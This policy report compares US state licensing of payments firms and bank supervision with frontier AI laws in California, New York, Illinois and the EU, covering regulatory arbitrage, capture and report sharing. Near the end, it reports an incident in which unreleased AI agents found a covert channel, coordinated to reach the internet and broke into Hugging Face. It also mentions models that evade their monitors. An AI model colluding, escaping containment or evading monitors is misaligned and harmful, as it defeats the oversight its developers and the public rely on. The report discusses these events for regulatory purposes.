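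One flawed approval doesn't prove that Malta was competing for business, and ESMA's review did not find that customers had lost money. But Malta fits the condition in the table because it has about one in 800 of the EU's people, so nearly all the losses from a bad license would fall elsewhere. The common rulebook made written requirements the same, but officials still differed in how carefully they applied them.

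### One office for general-purpose AI

In the EU, the European Commission's AI Office alone supervises the providers of general-purpose AI models, the kind that frontier developers build, so a developer cannot choose Malta's regulator over France's. National authorities supervise many other uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. The AI Office can demand documents, test models and restrict their sale, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

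The strictest duties apply to models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The office can also designate a smaller model that poses similar risks, as CSIS explains, so a developer can't be sure of avoiding these duties by staying just under the threshold. California considered a weaker rule, under which the attorney general would have reported dangerous smaller developers to the legislature, but dropped it.

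For Dell'Ariccia and Marquez, the drawback of centralization is that a single regulator has less flexibility to fit rules to each country. This matters less for AI models than for banks, because the same model serves users in every country. By centralizing, the EU still gives up the backup that a second regulator can provide.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) argues for competing overseers instead of a central regulator. Government would authorize several private bodies to certify AI developers. A developer could choose one and, by meeting its standards, gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. Nobody yet knows the best way to oversee AI, and competition among approaches might reveal it.

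The proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, and they would need to be strong. A private body with easy standards would attract developers, and people harmed by the misuse of a model could no longer sue its developer. Developers would gain from the weak standards while other people bore much of the harm.

### Routes open to AI developers

State AI laws have no mutual recognition, so a developer can't use a filing in California to avoid one in New York. It could still try five other ways to avoid stricter regulators.

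**Withdrawing from a state.** New York's law covers frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates in the state, so a developer with no operations there could avoid the law by blocking New York users. New York has about 6 percent of the American population, so a developer with $500 million in annual revenue spread evenly across the country would give up about $30 million a year to avoid paperwork and a fee. Blocking Californian users would not help many leading laboratories, because California's definition of a frontier developer has no geographic limit and they have their headquarters there.

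No frontier developer is known to have withdrawn from a state because of these laws, but Meta withheld models from Europe in 2024, saying that regulation there was too unpredictable. Its license for the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2 excluded people and companies based in the EU, though the text-only versions remained available. Meta's main dispute with European regulators was over using people's data for training. Changing the training data affects the model itself and costs far more than changing a safety report.

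A developer that keeps a model for internal use avoids the public transparency report. The state laws still require developers to report incidents and large developers to summarize internal risks, so large developers can't avoid most oversight this way, though the public might not learn that the model exists. The EU's law is weaker here because its main duties begin when a company puts a model on the European market.

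In California, a limited release to any outside party generally counts as deployment rather than internal use, unless its main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Anthropic said it restricted access to Mythos in April 2026 because the model could find software vulnerabilities. That was a safety decision, so it doesn't support the idea that disclosure laws lead developers to hide their models.

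The laws apply based on how much computation a developer used, regardless of where it trained the model. They cover a model trained in Abu Dhabi and offered in New York just as they cover one trained in Texas. American developers are building data centers overseas, but their announcements emphasize electricity and investment rather than regulation. Regulators would find it much harder to enforce the laws against a developer with no American staff, assets or customers. Binance was hard for American regulators to reach for years, even though it had millions of American customers.

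The widest gap is that developers can stay under the thresholds. Using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted only three models above 10²⁶ operations in May 2026 (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The true number above 10²⁶ is probably higher, since developers publish little about training and Epoch can estimate only some models.

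The state laws count the computation used in the further training that gives reasoning models much of their ability. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on a larger model's answers, and the laws probably do not count the larger model's training computation toward the smaller model's total. A large developer could therefore keep its biggest model in-house and sell a distilled version without publishing a transparency report for it. An early version of New York's law covered distilled models, but legislators removed the provision.

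Developers have already moved below the threshold for engineering reasons. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, before California's governor signed SB 53. Epoch estimated that GPT-5 took less computation to train than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had found that it could improve its models with less computation by training them further after the initial run.

The revenue test leaves a second gap. The laws combine the revenue of affiliated companies, so a developer can't escape by splitting itself in two. But they use revenue from the previous calendar year, so a developer whose revenue jumped from $400 million in 2026 to $5 billion in 2027 would not count as large until 2028. A laboratory that sells nothing might never count as large. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised billions of dollars while planning to release no product until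 it had built a safe superintelligence. Even if it trained a model above the threshold, it would escape the duties and penalties reserved for large developers.

Firms can avoid rules for frontier developers by building on foreign open-weight models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong reasoning model that anyone could download. By most estimates its training used far fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for a frontier developer. A California start-up that builds a product on such a model is not a frontier developer unless its own additional training takes the total over the threshold. The American cloud companies that host the model have no duties either, because California and New York regulate only developers. California's vetoed SB 1047 would also have covered companies that provide computing power.

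If a foreign laboratory did cross the thresholds, a state could sue it but might have no way to collect. The Justice Department had leverage over Binance because the exchange wanted the profits from American customers, but a laboratory that gives its model away has less to lose.

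## How licensing can come to favor the firms it covers

A company that can't avoid a regulator may still profit from the regulation. Calder, for example, can lobby for entry rules that smaller rivals cannot afford. Its examiners may go easy on it, and some may hope for a job there. Calder's fees also help pay for their department, which gives the department a reason to keep the company happy.

These four channels of capture can work independently, so a reform that closes one may leave the others open. Economists have measured lenient supervision well, but complaints about self-serving lobbying and about regulators who later join the industry are based mostly on single cases.

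### Incumbents that ask for a license

Before 2011, California licensed companies that sent money abroad but not companies that moved it within the country. A customer sending $200 to Fresno might therefore lack the protection of a licensed company's bond and reserves, which backed transfers abroad. The legislature closed that gap in 2010 with the Money Transmission Act. The Money Services Round Table, a trade group whose members included Western Union and MoneyGram, backed the bill. Those companies already held licenses in nearly every state, so the change cost them little, and it also applied to the phone apps that were starting to compete with them.

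Aaron Greenspan ran FaceCash, the barcode payment start-up that closed after the law took effect. He accused the large transmitters of using the law to shut out newcomers, and in November 2011 he sued California officials in federal court, arguing that it was unconstitutional. In 2013 he instead tried to use the law against his rivals. He sued Square, several other payments companies and their investors, alleging that the companies were competing without meeting the license requirement that had stopped him. Neither suit overturned the law or closed his rivals.

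The list of backers is good evidence of who expected to gain but weak evidence of capture, because the old law had a real gap and legislators who cared only about customers might have passed the same bill. Greenspan's better complaint is about how the state applied the law. By his account, the regulator would not tell him how much capital he needed. An established company can tolerate that uncertainty, but a start-up may not survive it. If the incumbents hoped to keep technology companies out altogether, they failed. Square and other well-funded firms kept growing, so the burden fell mainly on founders with little money.

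### Lenient supervision

State-chartered banks make it unusually easy to test whether some supervisors are more lenient than others. Under a 1994 law, federal and state examiners take turns inspecting the same bank, every 12 or 18 months. The schedule doesn't depend on how the bank is doing, so if one group consistently gives better marks, the difference is probably due to the examiners rather than the banks.

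*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compared the ratings that federal and state examiners gave from 1996 to 2010 as they took turns examining the same banks. Examiners score a bank from 1 (sound) to 5 (in serious trouble). Federal examiners made 62 percent of the downgrades, and 69 percent of those that took a bank to a score of 3 or worse. State examiners made 55 percent of the upgrades, partly reversing the federal ratings. The gap was widest in the score for the quality of management, which leaves the most room for judgment. During the federal turns, banks also held more capital and reported more bad loans and lower profits, but their lending grew just as fast.

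Agarwal and colleagues then examined why the gap was wider in some places and for some banks. The table shows the effect of changing each factor by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation in the sample.

| Factor | Increase in the gap between state and federal ratings |
|---|---|
| Higher unemployment in the state | About 50% |
| A larger bank | About 30% |
| Fewer state examiners leaving for jobs in finance | About 25% |
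| Slower growth in house prices | About 20% |
| Less state spending on training examiners | About 10% |

State officials went easier on banks when the local economy was weak, and states that invested less in their examiners were more lenient. Measures of corruption, such as convictions of public officials, did not explain which states were lenient. But an official who spares a weak bank to protect local jobs can leave depositors and the insurance fund as exposed as a corrupt official would.

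State regulators disputed an early version of the study. In a letter to the researchers, CSBS (2012) said that state and federal examiners confer about ratings regardless of who leads the examination, and that a harsher rating is not necessarily the right one. The first objection doesn't explain the result, because examiners who confer should end up with more similar ratings. The second is stronger. The researchers reply that a bank whose federal ratings had been worse than its state ratings was more likely to get into trouble later. But they count a bank as troubled when examiners rate it 4 or 5, so federal examiners may partly be confirming their own opinions. Bank failures are a more independent measure. States with more lenient examiners had more failures, but a bad local economy could cause both the leniency and the failures.

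CSBS also pointed out that federal supervisors had been lenient with the largest banks. In November 2008, as the government arranged a rescue of Citigroup, the chair of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation asked why the bank's liquidity still had a score of 3 when its main supervisor was close to shutting its national banks. The rotation study shows that federal examiners were tougher on ordinary banks, but it leaves out banks as large as Citigroup, so it is not evidence of how examiners treated them.

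A second study, *Does Regulatory Jurisdiction Affect the Quality of Investment-Adviser Regulation?* (Charoenwong, Kwan and Umar, 2019), examined investment advisers, who recommend stocks and funds to clients. In 2012 the Dodd-Frank Act moved advisers managing $25 million to $100 million from the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to state supervision. Their duties to clients stayed the same, and the size limit was unrelated to their conduct. The study compared their complaint rates from 2009 to 2014 with those of advisers who stayed under the SEC and managed up to $1 billion. After the move, the annual rate rose by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points relative to the comparison group, an increase of 30 to 40 percent on an average of about 1 percent.

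Complaints are an imperfect measure of misconduct. Reuter (2018) notes in *Discussion of "Regulator Jurisdiction and Investment Adviser Misconduct"* that regulators could differ in how often they detect misconduct and how often they wrongly suspect honest advisers. A rise in complaints might therefore mean that the states were better at finding problems. Charoenwong and colleagues answer that the rise was largest where states had the fewest staff per adviser, the slowest budget growth and the lowest salaries, and that it was larger for advisers farther from their regulator. If better detection explained the rise, the pattern should have been the opposite.

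Still, the study can't separate how much of the effect came from the states doing worse and how much from the SEC doing better, because the move gave the SEC more time for the advisers it kept. The researchers call the size of the effect "suggestive" for that reason. The link to state budgets also points more to a lack of resources than to capture. Extra money would help a state that lacks examiners, but examiners who protect local firms might use it to do more of the same.

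*Supranational supervision*, a study of European banks, found that national supervisors also gave larger banks preferential treatment, and that a central supervisor ended it. The central supervisor required banks to hold more capital than national supervisors did against loans to the same borrower. But banks' risk models became less informative, and some of the riskiest lending moved to smaller banks.

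### Regulators who join the industry

Benjamin Lawsky left DFS in June 2015, weeks after issuing the BitLicense, and opened a consulting firm. In November 2017 he joined the board of Ripple, a payments company whose subsidiary had received the second BitLicense in 2016. Daniel Alter, the department's general counsel while it wrote the rule, became general counsel of the exchange itBit, which DFS had chartered in May 2015.

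Critics can fairly say that the BitLicense's creators later earned money from companies it covered, but the timing makes Lawsky's case less suspicious. New York generally bars former officials from doing business before their old agency for two years, and he joined Ripple about 29 months after leaving DFS. His successors there approved Ripple's license a year after he left. Most of the industry also thought his rule was too strict, which makes it less likely that he wrote it to please a future employer.

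A strict rule can still benefit the people who wrote it. Complicated requirements raise the value of someone who understands them, and a license that few companies can get is worth more to those that have one. An outsider would need to know which provisions Lawsky's staff recommended, which he changed, and whether he was already considering work in the private sector to tell whether that motive affected the BitLicense. Public accounts of his career don't include this information, so the case is only suggestive.

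Broader evidence goes against the idea that bank examiners trade leniency for jobs. Agarwal and colleagues used résumés from a networking website to calculate how many former state bank examiners had gone on to jobs in finance. States with more such moves were stricter, whereas such trades should have made them more lenient. The researchers suspect that good examiners are stricter and also find it easier to get jobs in finance, because banks want to hire people who find problems. The test compares states, so it cannot rule out that a particular examiner did a favor for a particular bank.

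### Fees that depend on keeping firms

Many financial regulators charge fees to the companies they supervise, which protects the regulators from budget cuts and makes the industry pay for its own oversight. This becomes dangerous when a company can switch to another regulator and pay its fees there instead.

Washington Mutual's collapse in September 2008 remains the largest bank failure in American history. The bank supplied 12 to 15 percent of the revenue of its main supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, which would have lost that income if the bank had switched regulators. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, had switched to the same office in 2007 after its previous federal regulators grew critical of its lending.

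Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2011. The banks it had supervised then became more likely to recognize losses on their loans, which suggests that the office had been letting them hide those losses. But most of these banks moved to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which is also funded by fees, so fee funding alone doesn't make a supervisor lenient. The Office of Thrift Supervision may have been lenient because it relied on fees and feared losing a bank that paid large ones, or because of habits that had little to do with money.

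The effect of fees is hard to isolate because the banks that pay the most are also the biggest. *Funding and Incentives of Regulators* (Kisin and Manela, 2014) examines this effect for banks. The rotation study also found that the leniency gap was about 30 percent wider for a bank one standard deviation larger. State supervisors charge banks according to size, while federal examiners in the rotation charge nothing for examinations, so fee pressure would produce this pattern. But a larger bank also employs more local people, is harder for examiners to understand, and can more easily afford to switch to a federal charter, any of which could also explain the wider gap.

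### How the channels would work in AI

An AI licensing office would have very few firms to supervise. If eight developers split the cost of New York's AI office equally, each would pay 12.5 percent of the office's budget, about the same share that Washington Mutual paid of its supervisor's budget.

Unlike Washington Mutual, New York's developers cannot move to another supervisor. If one leaves the market, the others pay more and the office still recovers its costs, so the fee rule gives the office little reason to please any single developer. But the developers share a reason to keep the office small, because each new examiner raises all their bills, and they can make that case to the legislature that sets its budget.

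Examiners' job prospects could cause more trouble than the fees. A bank examiner who annoys one bank can apply to thousands of others, but someone who has spent years evaluating frontier models may have only a handful of private employers to choose from, most of them regulated by the licensing office. People already move between AI companies and government. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, became head of safety at the federal AI Safety Institute in 2024, and the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, joined Anthropic in 2025. The institute tested models by agreement and had no power to refuse a license, so neither move involved the kind of decision a company would want to influence, but a licensing office would make such decisions constantly.

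Developers also know more about their models than any official does. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that officials who recognize their own ignorance turn to dominant companies for expertise, even though those companies have a stake in the answer. Seven of the 24 contributors to the 2023 licensing paper by Anderljung and colleagues were affiliated with a leading AI company, which shows how difficult it was to write about regulating frontier models without the people who build them. These affiliations don't discredit the proposal, which says that contributors may not agree with all of it.

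Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, recommend starting with broad principles, such as a duty to develop models safely, because regulators cannot yet write good detailed rules. They also recommend close oversight and urgent work to build regulators' expertise. In the bank ratings, state and federal examiners disagreed most about management, where the standard was vaguest. A rule that tells developers to be safe would likewise leave almost everything to judgment, and an office without its own experts would have to rely on the companies for that judgment.

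One recent study finds less industry dominance than these arguments predict. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, analyzed 2,664 comments that companies, universities, advocacy groups and others sent to federal agencies in 40 proceedings about AI. For comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, and universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. This makes it unlikely that companies are overwhelming agencies with technical material through public comments. The study doesn't cover private meetings, and the researchers removed reports attached to comments, where a company might put its own technical work. An agency might also give more weight to one claim from OpenAI about its own model than to fifty academic citations.

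### What AI companies have lobbied for

The AI industry's political spending has grown quickly. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI nearly doubled its federal lobbying to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its own to $3.53 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, roughly the same as in previous years. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone.

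Political donations are much larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave to political groups before the November midterm elections. The center, which campaigns for stricter rules on political money, says they copied the cryptocurrency industry. They give mainly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

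Most of this money has not gone toward a license that would keep rivals out. The largest network, Leading the Future, got much of its money from an OpenAI executive and investors in the company, and it aims to stop state AI rules, according to Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*. A rival network, Public First, wants more regulation and has received money from Anthropic. The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to an analysis by The Intercept reported in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Of that, $21.3 million was spent for or against Alex Bores, who wrote an AI regulation bill in the New York state legislature and lost his primary for Congress.

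A single defeat doesn't show that the money decided the race, particularly when some of it was on his side. The industry did badly in the general election, where most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, including the PACs' biggest bet, in South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The spending may still discourage legislators who fear becoming the next target from introducing bills, but that effect would be hard to detect.

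Altman called for licensing in 2023 but was warning against government approval two years later, which fits poorly with the theory that leading AI companies want licensing to keep out competitors. Ball observes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for regulatory barriers in recent decades. He also expects pressure from doctors, lawyers and teachers whose work AI might replace, and who could use a central regulator to slow it down. A licensing office could thus come to serve professions that it does not regulate.

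Companies can also shape a rule by pushing its duties onto others. According to *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), Google and Microsoft urged the European Union to put obligations on the businesses that use general-purpose models instead of on the companies that provide them. That would have made many small firms answer for systems they had not built and could not inspect. The paper also warns that big companies might instead seek safety standards, because they can spread the fixed cost of compliance over more revenue.

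### Whether a size limit protects small firms

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of stirring up fear to capture its regulators. Anthropic had supported California's SB 53. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that the law exempts companies with annual revenue under $500 million from its main requirements. On this view, a company trying to keep start-ups out would not support such a law.

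That reply is strong for most start-ups, which build products on other companies' models and would face no direct costs from licensing. It is weaker for the few companies that might one day challenge Anthropic or OpenAI. Suppose a laboratory with $450 million in revenue has a model nearly as good as theirs. If the state licensed large developers, the laboratory would need a license just as it became a serious competitor, and a slow review could keep its next model off the market while the established companies sold theirs.

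A transition rule could solve most of that problem by letting a developer that crosses the threshold keep operating, under interim safety conditions, while the office reviews its application. New York similarly let companies that met its first BitLicense deadline operate during review. The revenue threshold would also need watching. If large companies began to ask for a lower one, with no new evidence that small developers were dangerous, the charge that they were using licensing to keep out competitors would be much more convincing.

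### Which remedies fit which problem

Publishing reasons for decisions takes little effort and helps limit favoritism. Regulators tend to explain refusals because refused companies complain. Approvals need explanation more, since the public rarely knows enough to object to them. An AI office could publish the tests it relied on, the objections its staff raised, and its reasons for overruling them. This requirement would make an honest office's ignorance easier to see but do little to fix it.

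Outside audits bring in expertise that the office lacks, but they can recreate the fee problem if the company chooses and pays the auditor, as it will in Illinois. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat normally hired their own pollution auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. In a two-year experiment there by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), a randomly chosen group of plants received randomly assigned auditors, who were paid a fixed fee from a common fund and had their results spot-checked. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which one mattered most. An AI law could adopt all of these changes, but with so few qualified auditors, random assignment might often pair a developer with a firm that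 also wants its consulting work.

The two American studies give some support to paying regulators better. Investment advisers drew more new complaints in states that paid their regulators less, and bank examiners were softer in states that spent less on training. Bonuses for good decisions are harder to design. An article from the Cato Institute argues for contracts that tie examiners' pay to outside measures. It criticizes the bonuses that 2,000 federal bank examiners received in 2006, because agencies pay such bonuses in good times and do not take them back in bad ones. Banks have outside measures, such as the price of their debt, but nobody has a comparable measure of whether a frontier model is safe. A bonus for finding few problems would reward examiners for not looking for them.

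Cooling-off rules, which make officials wait before joining a company they regulated, respond more to how Lawsky's move looked than to any demonstrated harm. A long ban could also backfire. The tougher states were those whose examiners could find work in finance, and an AI researcher might refuse a government job that barred them from the industry afterward. A narrower rule would bar officials, for a year or two, from working for a developer whose application they had handled, and would require them to withdraw from a case as soon as they discussed a job with the company. Because the field has only a handful of employers, even this rule would significantly limit officials' job options, so the office would have to compensate them for it.

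Fees are the easiest channel to fix. A law can set the total budget in advance and divide it among firms by a published formula, so that a refusal or a fine never changes the office's income. New York's office recovers its full costs whatever it decides, but the act does not give the formula for dividing them. Penalties should go to the state's general funds, because an office that keeps them would be biased toward imposing them.

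A second enforcer helps if it can act on its own. Before the 1994 law, federal and state regulators supervised many state banks at the same time. Once the examiners began to alternate, the same banks received better ratings than comparable banks elsewhere and reported fewer bad loans. Alternating saved money by halving the stricter examiner's visits, but Agarwal and colleagues conclude that sharing the work diluted the tougher regulator's control.

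New York avoids that problem by dividing the work between DFS and the attorney general, each of which has its own year-round duties. But incident reports go only to DFS, which may share them but does not have to. If the department grew too close to a developer and withheld a report, the attorney general might never learn that there were grounds to sue. Illinois closes that gap by sending each report to the attorney general as well as to its emergency agency, which requires only a second copy.

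## Shared applications and joint examinations

Checking the same company 49 times is far more expensive than sending a second agency a copy of a report. Since 2008, state financial regulators have built shared systems to avoid some of that repeated work. They first shared application forms, then the review of applications, and later began to examine and penalize companies together. Each state kept its own licensing law, which limited the savings.

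### One set of forms

State regulators opened NMLS in January 2008 for mortgage companies, and a federal law soon made it compulsory in that business. Money transmitters began using it in 2012. Calder fills in one company form covering its owners, officers, bank accounts and past dealings with regulators, and each senior officer fills in one personal form. Every state where Calder applies sees the same record, so if the finance chief resigns, Calder updates the form only once.

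Calder must still pay each state's fee, upload any extra documents it requires, and wait for its decision. NMLS stores applications but does not decide them, so California can approve Calder while Texas asks for more capital based on the same record.

States now supervise more than 34,000 nonbank companies, including lenders and debt collectors, through the system, according to CSBS's *State Regulators Issue $80 Million Penalty to Block, Inc., Cash App*. Anyone can use the system's public website to check whether a company has a license and whether regulators have penalized it. Regulators do not publish the founders' fingerprints and credit reports.

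A state regulator that gives a company's confidential file to another state might lose the right to withhold it in a lawsuit, and the second state's public records law might not protect it. The 2008 federal law addresses both problems for NMLS. A document that was confidential before it entered the system remains confidential, and it is generally protected from public records requests and private lawsuits. Regulators can share it with each other without losing that protection. The law at first covered sharing only among mortgage regulators, but Congress extended it to financial services regulators in December 2015.

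### One review of the common parts

With NMLS alone, ten states could each review the same business plan separately. In September 2017 Washington State's financial regulator asked a handful of other states to rely on one another's reviews (Washington DFI (2018)). Seven states had signed an agreement by February 2018. National Law Review's *A Small, But Promising, Step Towards State Money Transmitter Licensing Harmonization* (2018) lists them as Georgia, Illinois, Kansas, Massachusetts, Tennessee, Texas and Washington. California and New York, where applicants have traditionally waited longest, were not among the original signatories.

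The agreement divides the review into two phases. In the first, one state checks the requirements that all the states share. CSBS's *23 States Join Multistate Licensing Agreement for Financial Services Companies* lists these as the business plan, the owners and their backgrounds, the company's finances, and its compliance with federal anti-money-laundering law. That state then certifies the result to the others, though NMLS's guide (2024) warns applicants that the certification "is NOT a license". In the second phase, Calder applies to other participating states by updating its company form, and each state checks only its own additional requirements.

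In an early four-month pilot, three companies received 27 licenses, with two more pending (Washington DFI's *Winter 2019 Newsletter* (2019)). A second pilot with 15 companies had produced 72 licenses by July 2019, by which time 23 states had joined (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *23 states agree to standardize state licensing for money services businesses* (2019)).

By 2023, 33 states were taking part, and CSBS credits the agreement with reducing licensing time for new companies by 9 percent, or about 33 days for a company that would otherwise wait a year. The agreement's own effect may be smaller, since companies that choose the program may be better prepared than others.

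The saving is probably only 9 percent, despite all the repeated reading the program removes, because it saves regulators more time than it saves applicants. Suppose each state spends 100 hours on the common parts of Calder's application and 40 hours on its own requirements. Ten states working separately would spend 1,400 hours, but under the agreement they would spend 500. Calder's wait might hardly change. Ten separate states can review its application at the same time, so Calder waits for the slowest one. Under the agreement, it waits until the first state finishes and then for the slowest of the others, where the application may sit in a queue before anyone opens it.

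### One examination for 78 companies

CSBS applied the same idea to companies that already had licenses. After a pilot in 2019 and 2020, it launched "One Company, One Exam" in September 2020. The launch was probably related to a federal proposal for a national payments charter, which would have let companies bypass state licenses. Mondaq's *State Bank Regulators Launch Single Exam Plan for Multistate Money Transmitters* describes the launch as following that proposal.

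The program covers companies licensed in at least 40 states. In 2020 there were 78, which together moved more than $1 trillion a year, according to CSBS's *State Regulators Roll Out One Company, One Exam for Nationwide Payments Firms*. One state leads each examination, and examiners from several others take part. By late March 2021, 13 companies had finished or were undergoing their joint examination (ICBA's *Large Payments Companies Move to Single Exam* (2021)).

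CSBS promised in one publication that the single examination was "to satisfy all state regulatory requirements" and in another that it "seeks to satisfy" them. The second version was more accurate, because states kept the power to examine companies themselves.

Calder would not qualify, because it would hold only 11 licenses even after expanding to ten more states. The companies that do qualify are the most able to afford separate examinations. Starting with them would save the most examiner hours, but it would help small competitors less than starting with Calder.

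### The Block and Wise settlements

Two well-known payments companies, Block and Wise, received penalties in the first half of 2025 and the following summer. Block runs Cash App, which more than 50 million people use to send money, and Wise specializes in sending money abroad.

| | Block, joint case | Block, New York's case | Wise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period examined | January 2021 to March 2023 | February 2021 to September 2022 | July 2022 to September 2023 |
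| States that examined the company | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Regulators that took part in the order | 48 | 1 | 6 |
| Date of the order | January 2025 | April 2025 | July 2025 |
| Payment | $80 million | $40 million | $4.2 million |
| Outside check on the repairs | Independent consultant | Monitor | Independent tester |

In the joint Block case, all the regulators based their settlement on one report by examiners from eight states. The examiners, from California, Colorado, Kentucky, Massachusetts, New Hampshire, Ohio, Texas and Washington, began in May 2023, sent Block the report that November and received its response a month later. A committee of five states represented all the regulators in dealing with Block. Regulators found that Block was not meeting some of its duties to verify customers' identities, report suspicious activity and control high-risk accounts. Block neither admitted nor denied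 wrongdoing.

The regulators divided the penalty equally, so each received about $1.6 million (Pennsylvania Department of Banking and Securities). That is a large sum for a state acting on its own. When Idaho penalized Prime Trust, the Nevada trust company, state law limited the fine to $25,000.

New York had meanwhile run its own examinations of Block's money transmission and virtual currency businesses. These covered periods entirely within that of the joint examination, so two groups of examiners looked at many of the same months. The DFS order gives far more detail than the joint settlement. Customers could open many accounts with different email addresses and phone numbers, and 25 to 30 people connected to a Russian criminal network had opened 8,359. Block did not automatically stop bitcoin transfers to wallets linked to terrorism until the link exceeded 10 percent, although sending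 any money to them is illegal.

Block told Axios that the New York case was its last open state money transmission case (*Block settles with New York for $40 million over compliance failures*, 2025). Block now had one outside reviewer examining its anti-money-laundering program for 48 regulators and another doing so for New York. The penalties from the 48 regulators and New York together came to about 2.3 percent of Cash App's 2024 gross profit.

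New York did join the examination of Wise. The consent order cites late reports of suspicious activity, unreliable customer data, too few independent reviews, and violations of a federal remittance rule. American Banker's *Wise fined $4.2 million for multistate compliance lapses* reported that Colorado, Washington and Wyoming helped examine the company but did not take part in the penalty. The order required Wise to reopen two years of closed accounts to look for suspicious activity it should have reported. Wise did not admit wrongdoing.

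### What earlier examinations missed

According to the DFS order, Block's backlog of unreviewed alerts about suspicious transactions grew from about 18,000 in 2018 to more than 169,000 by 2020, before the joint examination began. GAO heard in 2018 that states examined the most widely licensed transmitters at least every 14 months. If states kept to that schedule with Block, they would have examined it at least four times between the start of 2018 and May 2023.

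Either those examiners missed the growing backlog, or they noticed it and could not get Block to fix it. The joint settlement mentions problems in "this and past examination cycles", which fits both explanations. Examination reports are normally confidential, so outsiders cannot check what each state knew.

The Wise order is clearer, because one of its findings was that the company had not promptly corrected problems found in earlier examinations and audits. A joint examination helps with this because a company that ignores one small state may listen to 48 regulators, any of which could act against its license.

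Neither case proves that joint examiners are better at finding problems. New York alone found serious failings at Block in the same period, and nobody compared joint and single-state examinations of similar companies. Joint examinations are not quick either. The Block settlement came 14 months after the examiners' report, and Wise's order came 21 months after the end of the period examined.

### Where the savings stopped

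These tools removed repeated work only where the states wanted the same thing. NMLS let Calder enter its net worth once, but states could still require different amounts. The licensing agreement has a single checklist for the first phase and separate state checklists for the second. NMLS's *Multistate MSB Licensing Agreement Program* lists the complaints the agreement was meant to address, including differences in legal requirements, staffing, processing times and interpretation. A shared review cannot remove differences in law or give a slow state more staff.

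A single state can therefore undo part of the saving. If nine states accept the common review and a tenth also requires audited accounts prepared in a particular way, Calder must prepare those accounts for all its operations, because it can't audit one state's share separately. The tenth state bears little of the cost, so it has little reason to drop the requirement.

Even states with similar laws can apply them differently. Thirty-one states have adopted at least part of the 2021 model law, but CSBS acknowledges in *Money Transmission Modernization Act (MTMA)* that "uneven adoption and interpretation" have led examiners to apply it differently. CSBS now takes questions from the field and issues common guidance on some of them.

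A planned rebuild of NMLS would restrict states more directly. Under the new design, which builds on the licensing agreement, every nonbank financial company would have to meet core requirements that no state agency could alter. States could presumably still add other requirements, so the gain in uniformity depends on how much they agree to include in the core.

### Carrying AI safety reports between states

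The most valuable reports for AI regulators may be about models the public has never used. Narayan cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents with the usual safeguards turned off. Most of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model. The agents found an unintended way to communicate, worked together to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

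States will learn about such models mainly through the confidential summaries of internal risk that California, Illinois and New York require. Narayan proposes that New York share safety reports with other states through a platform that financial regulators already use, which would require no new legislation.

The RAISE Act lets DFS share the reports, but the act's protection against public records requests would not cover a copy held in Ohio, which has its own public records law.

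The federal protection for NMLS might fill that gap. It applies to "any information or material" provided to the system, so a lawyer could argue that it covers an AI safety report. No court is known to have decided this, and Congress was plainly thinking of financial records. CSBS runs a separate system that examiners use to exchange documents with companies. The statute does not name that system, so protection for reports sent through it might depend more on agreements between the states.

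A bigger difficulty is that AI reports in California and Illinois go to emergency agencies, while CSBS's members are financial regulators. The federal law protects sharing among officials who oversee financial services. If DFS sent a report to California over the financial platform, the report would reach the state's financial regulator, which has no role under SB 53 and would have to pass it to the emergency office, where the federal protection might no longer apply. CSBS could give the emergency agencies accounts, but only Congress could clearly extend the protection to them.

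A state might also share its reports with another state that cannot share its own in return. California lets its emergency office send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies", which may mean only California's own agencies. Before relying on an exchange of reports, New York would want a written agreement about what California and Illinois could send back.

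These three states have the least to gain from sharing, however, because a large developer operating in all of them must file with each one anyway. Sharing would still let their officials notice if a company described the same incident differently to each state. States with no AI law or AI office would learn the most. Their bank regulators could not order a developer to do anything, but they could warn local banks that a new model was unusually good at breaking into networks.

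A warning doesn't require the full report, and each extra copy raises the risk of a breach. A shared platform could avoid storing 50 copies, but it would still have many users in many agencies, and a thief would need only one account with access to the report. NMLS was built for the records of ordinary financial companies, which would interest foreign intelligence services far less than a summary of how a laboratory's strongest model evades its monitors.

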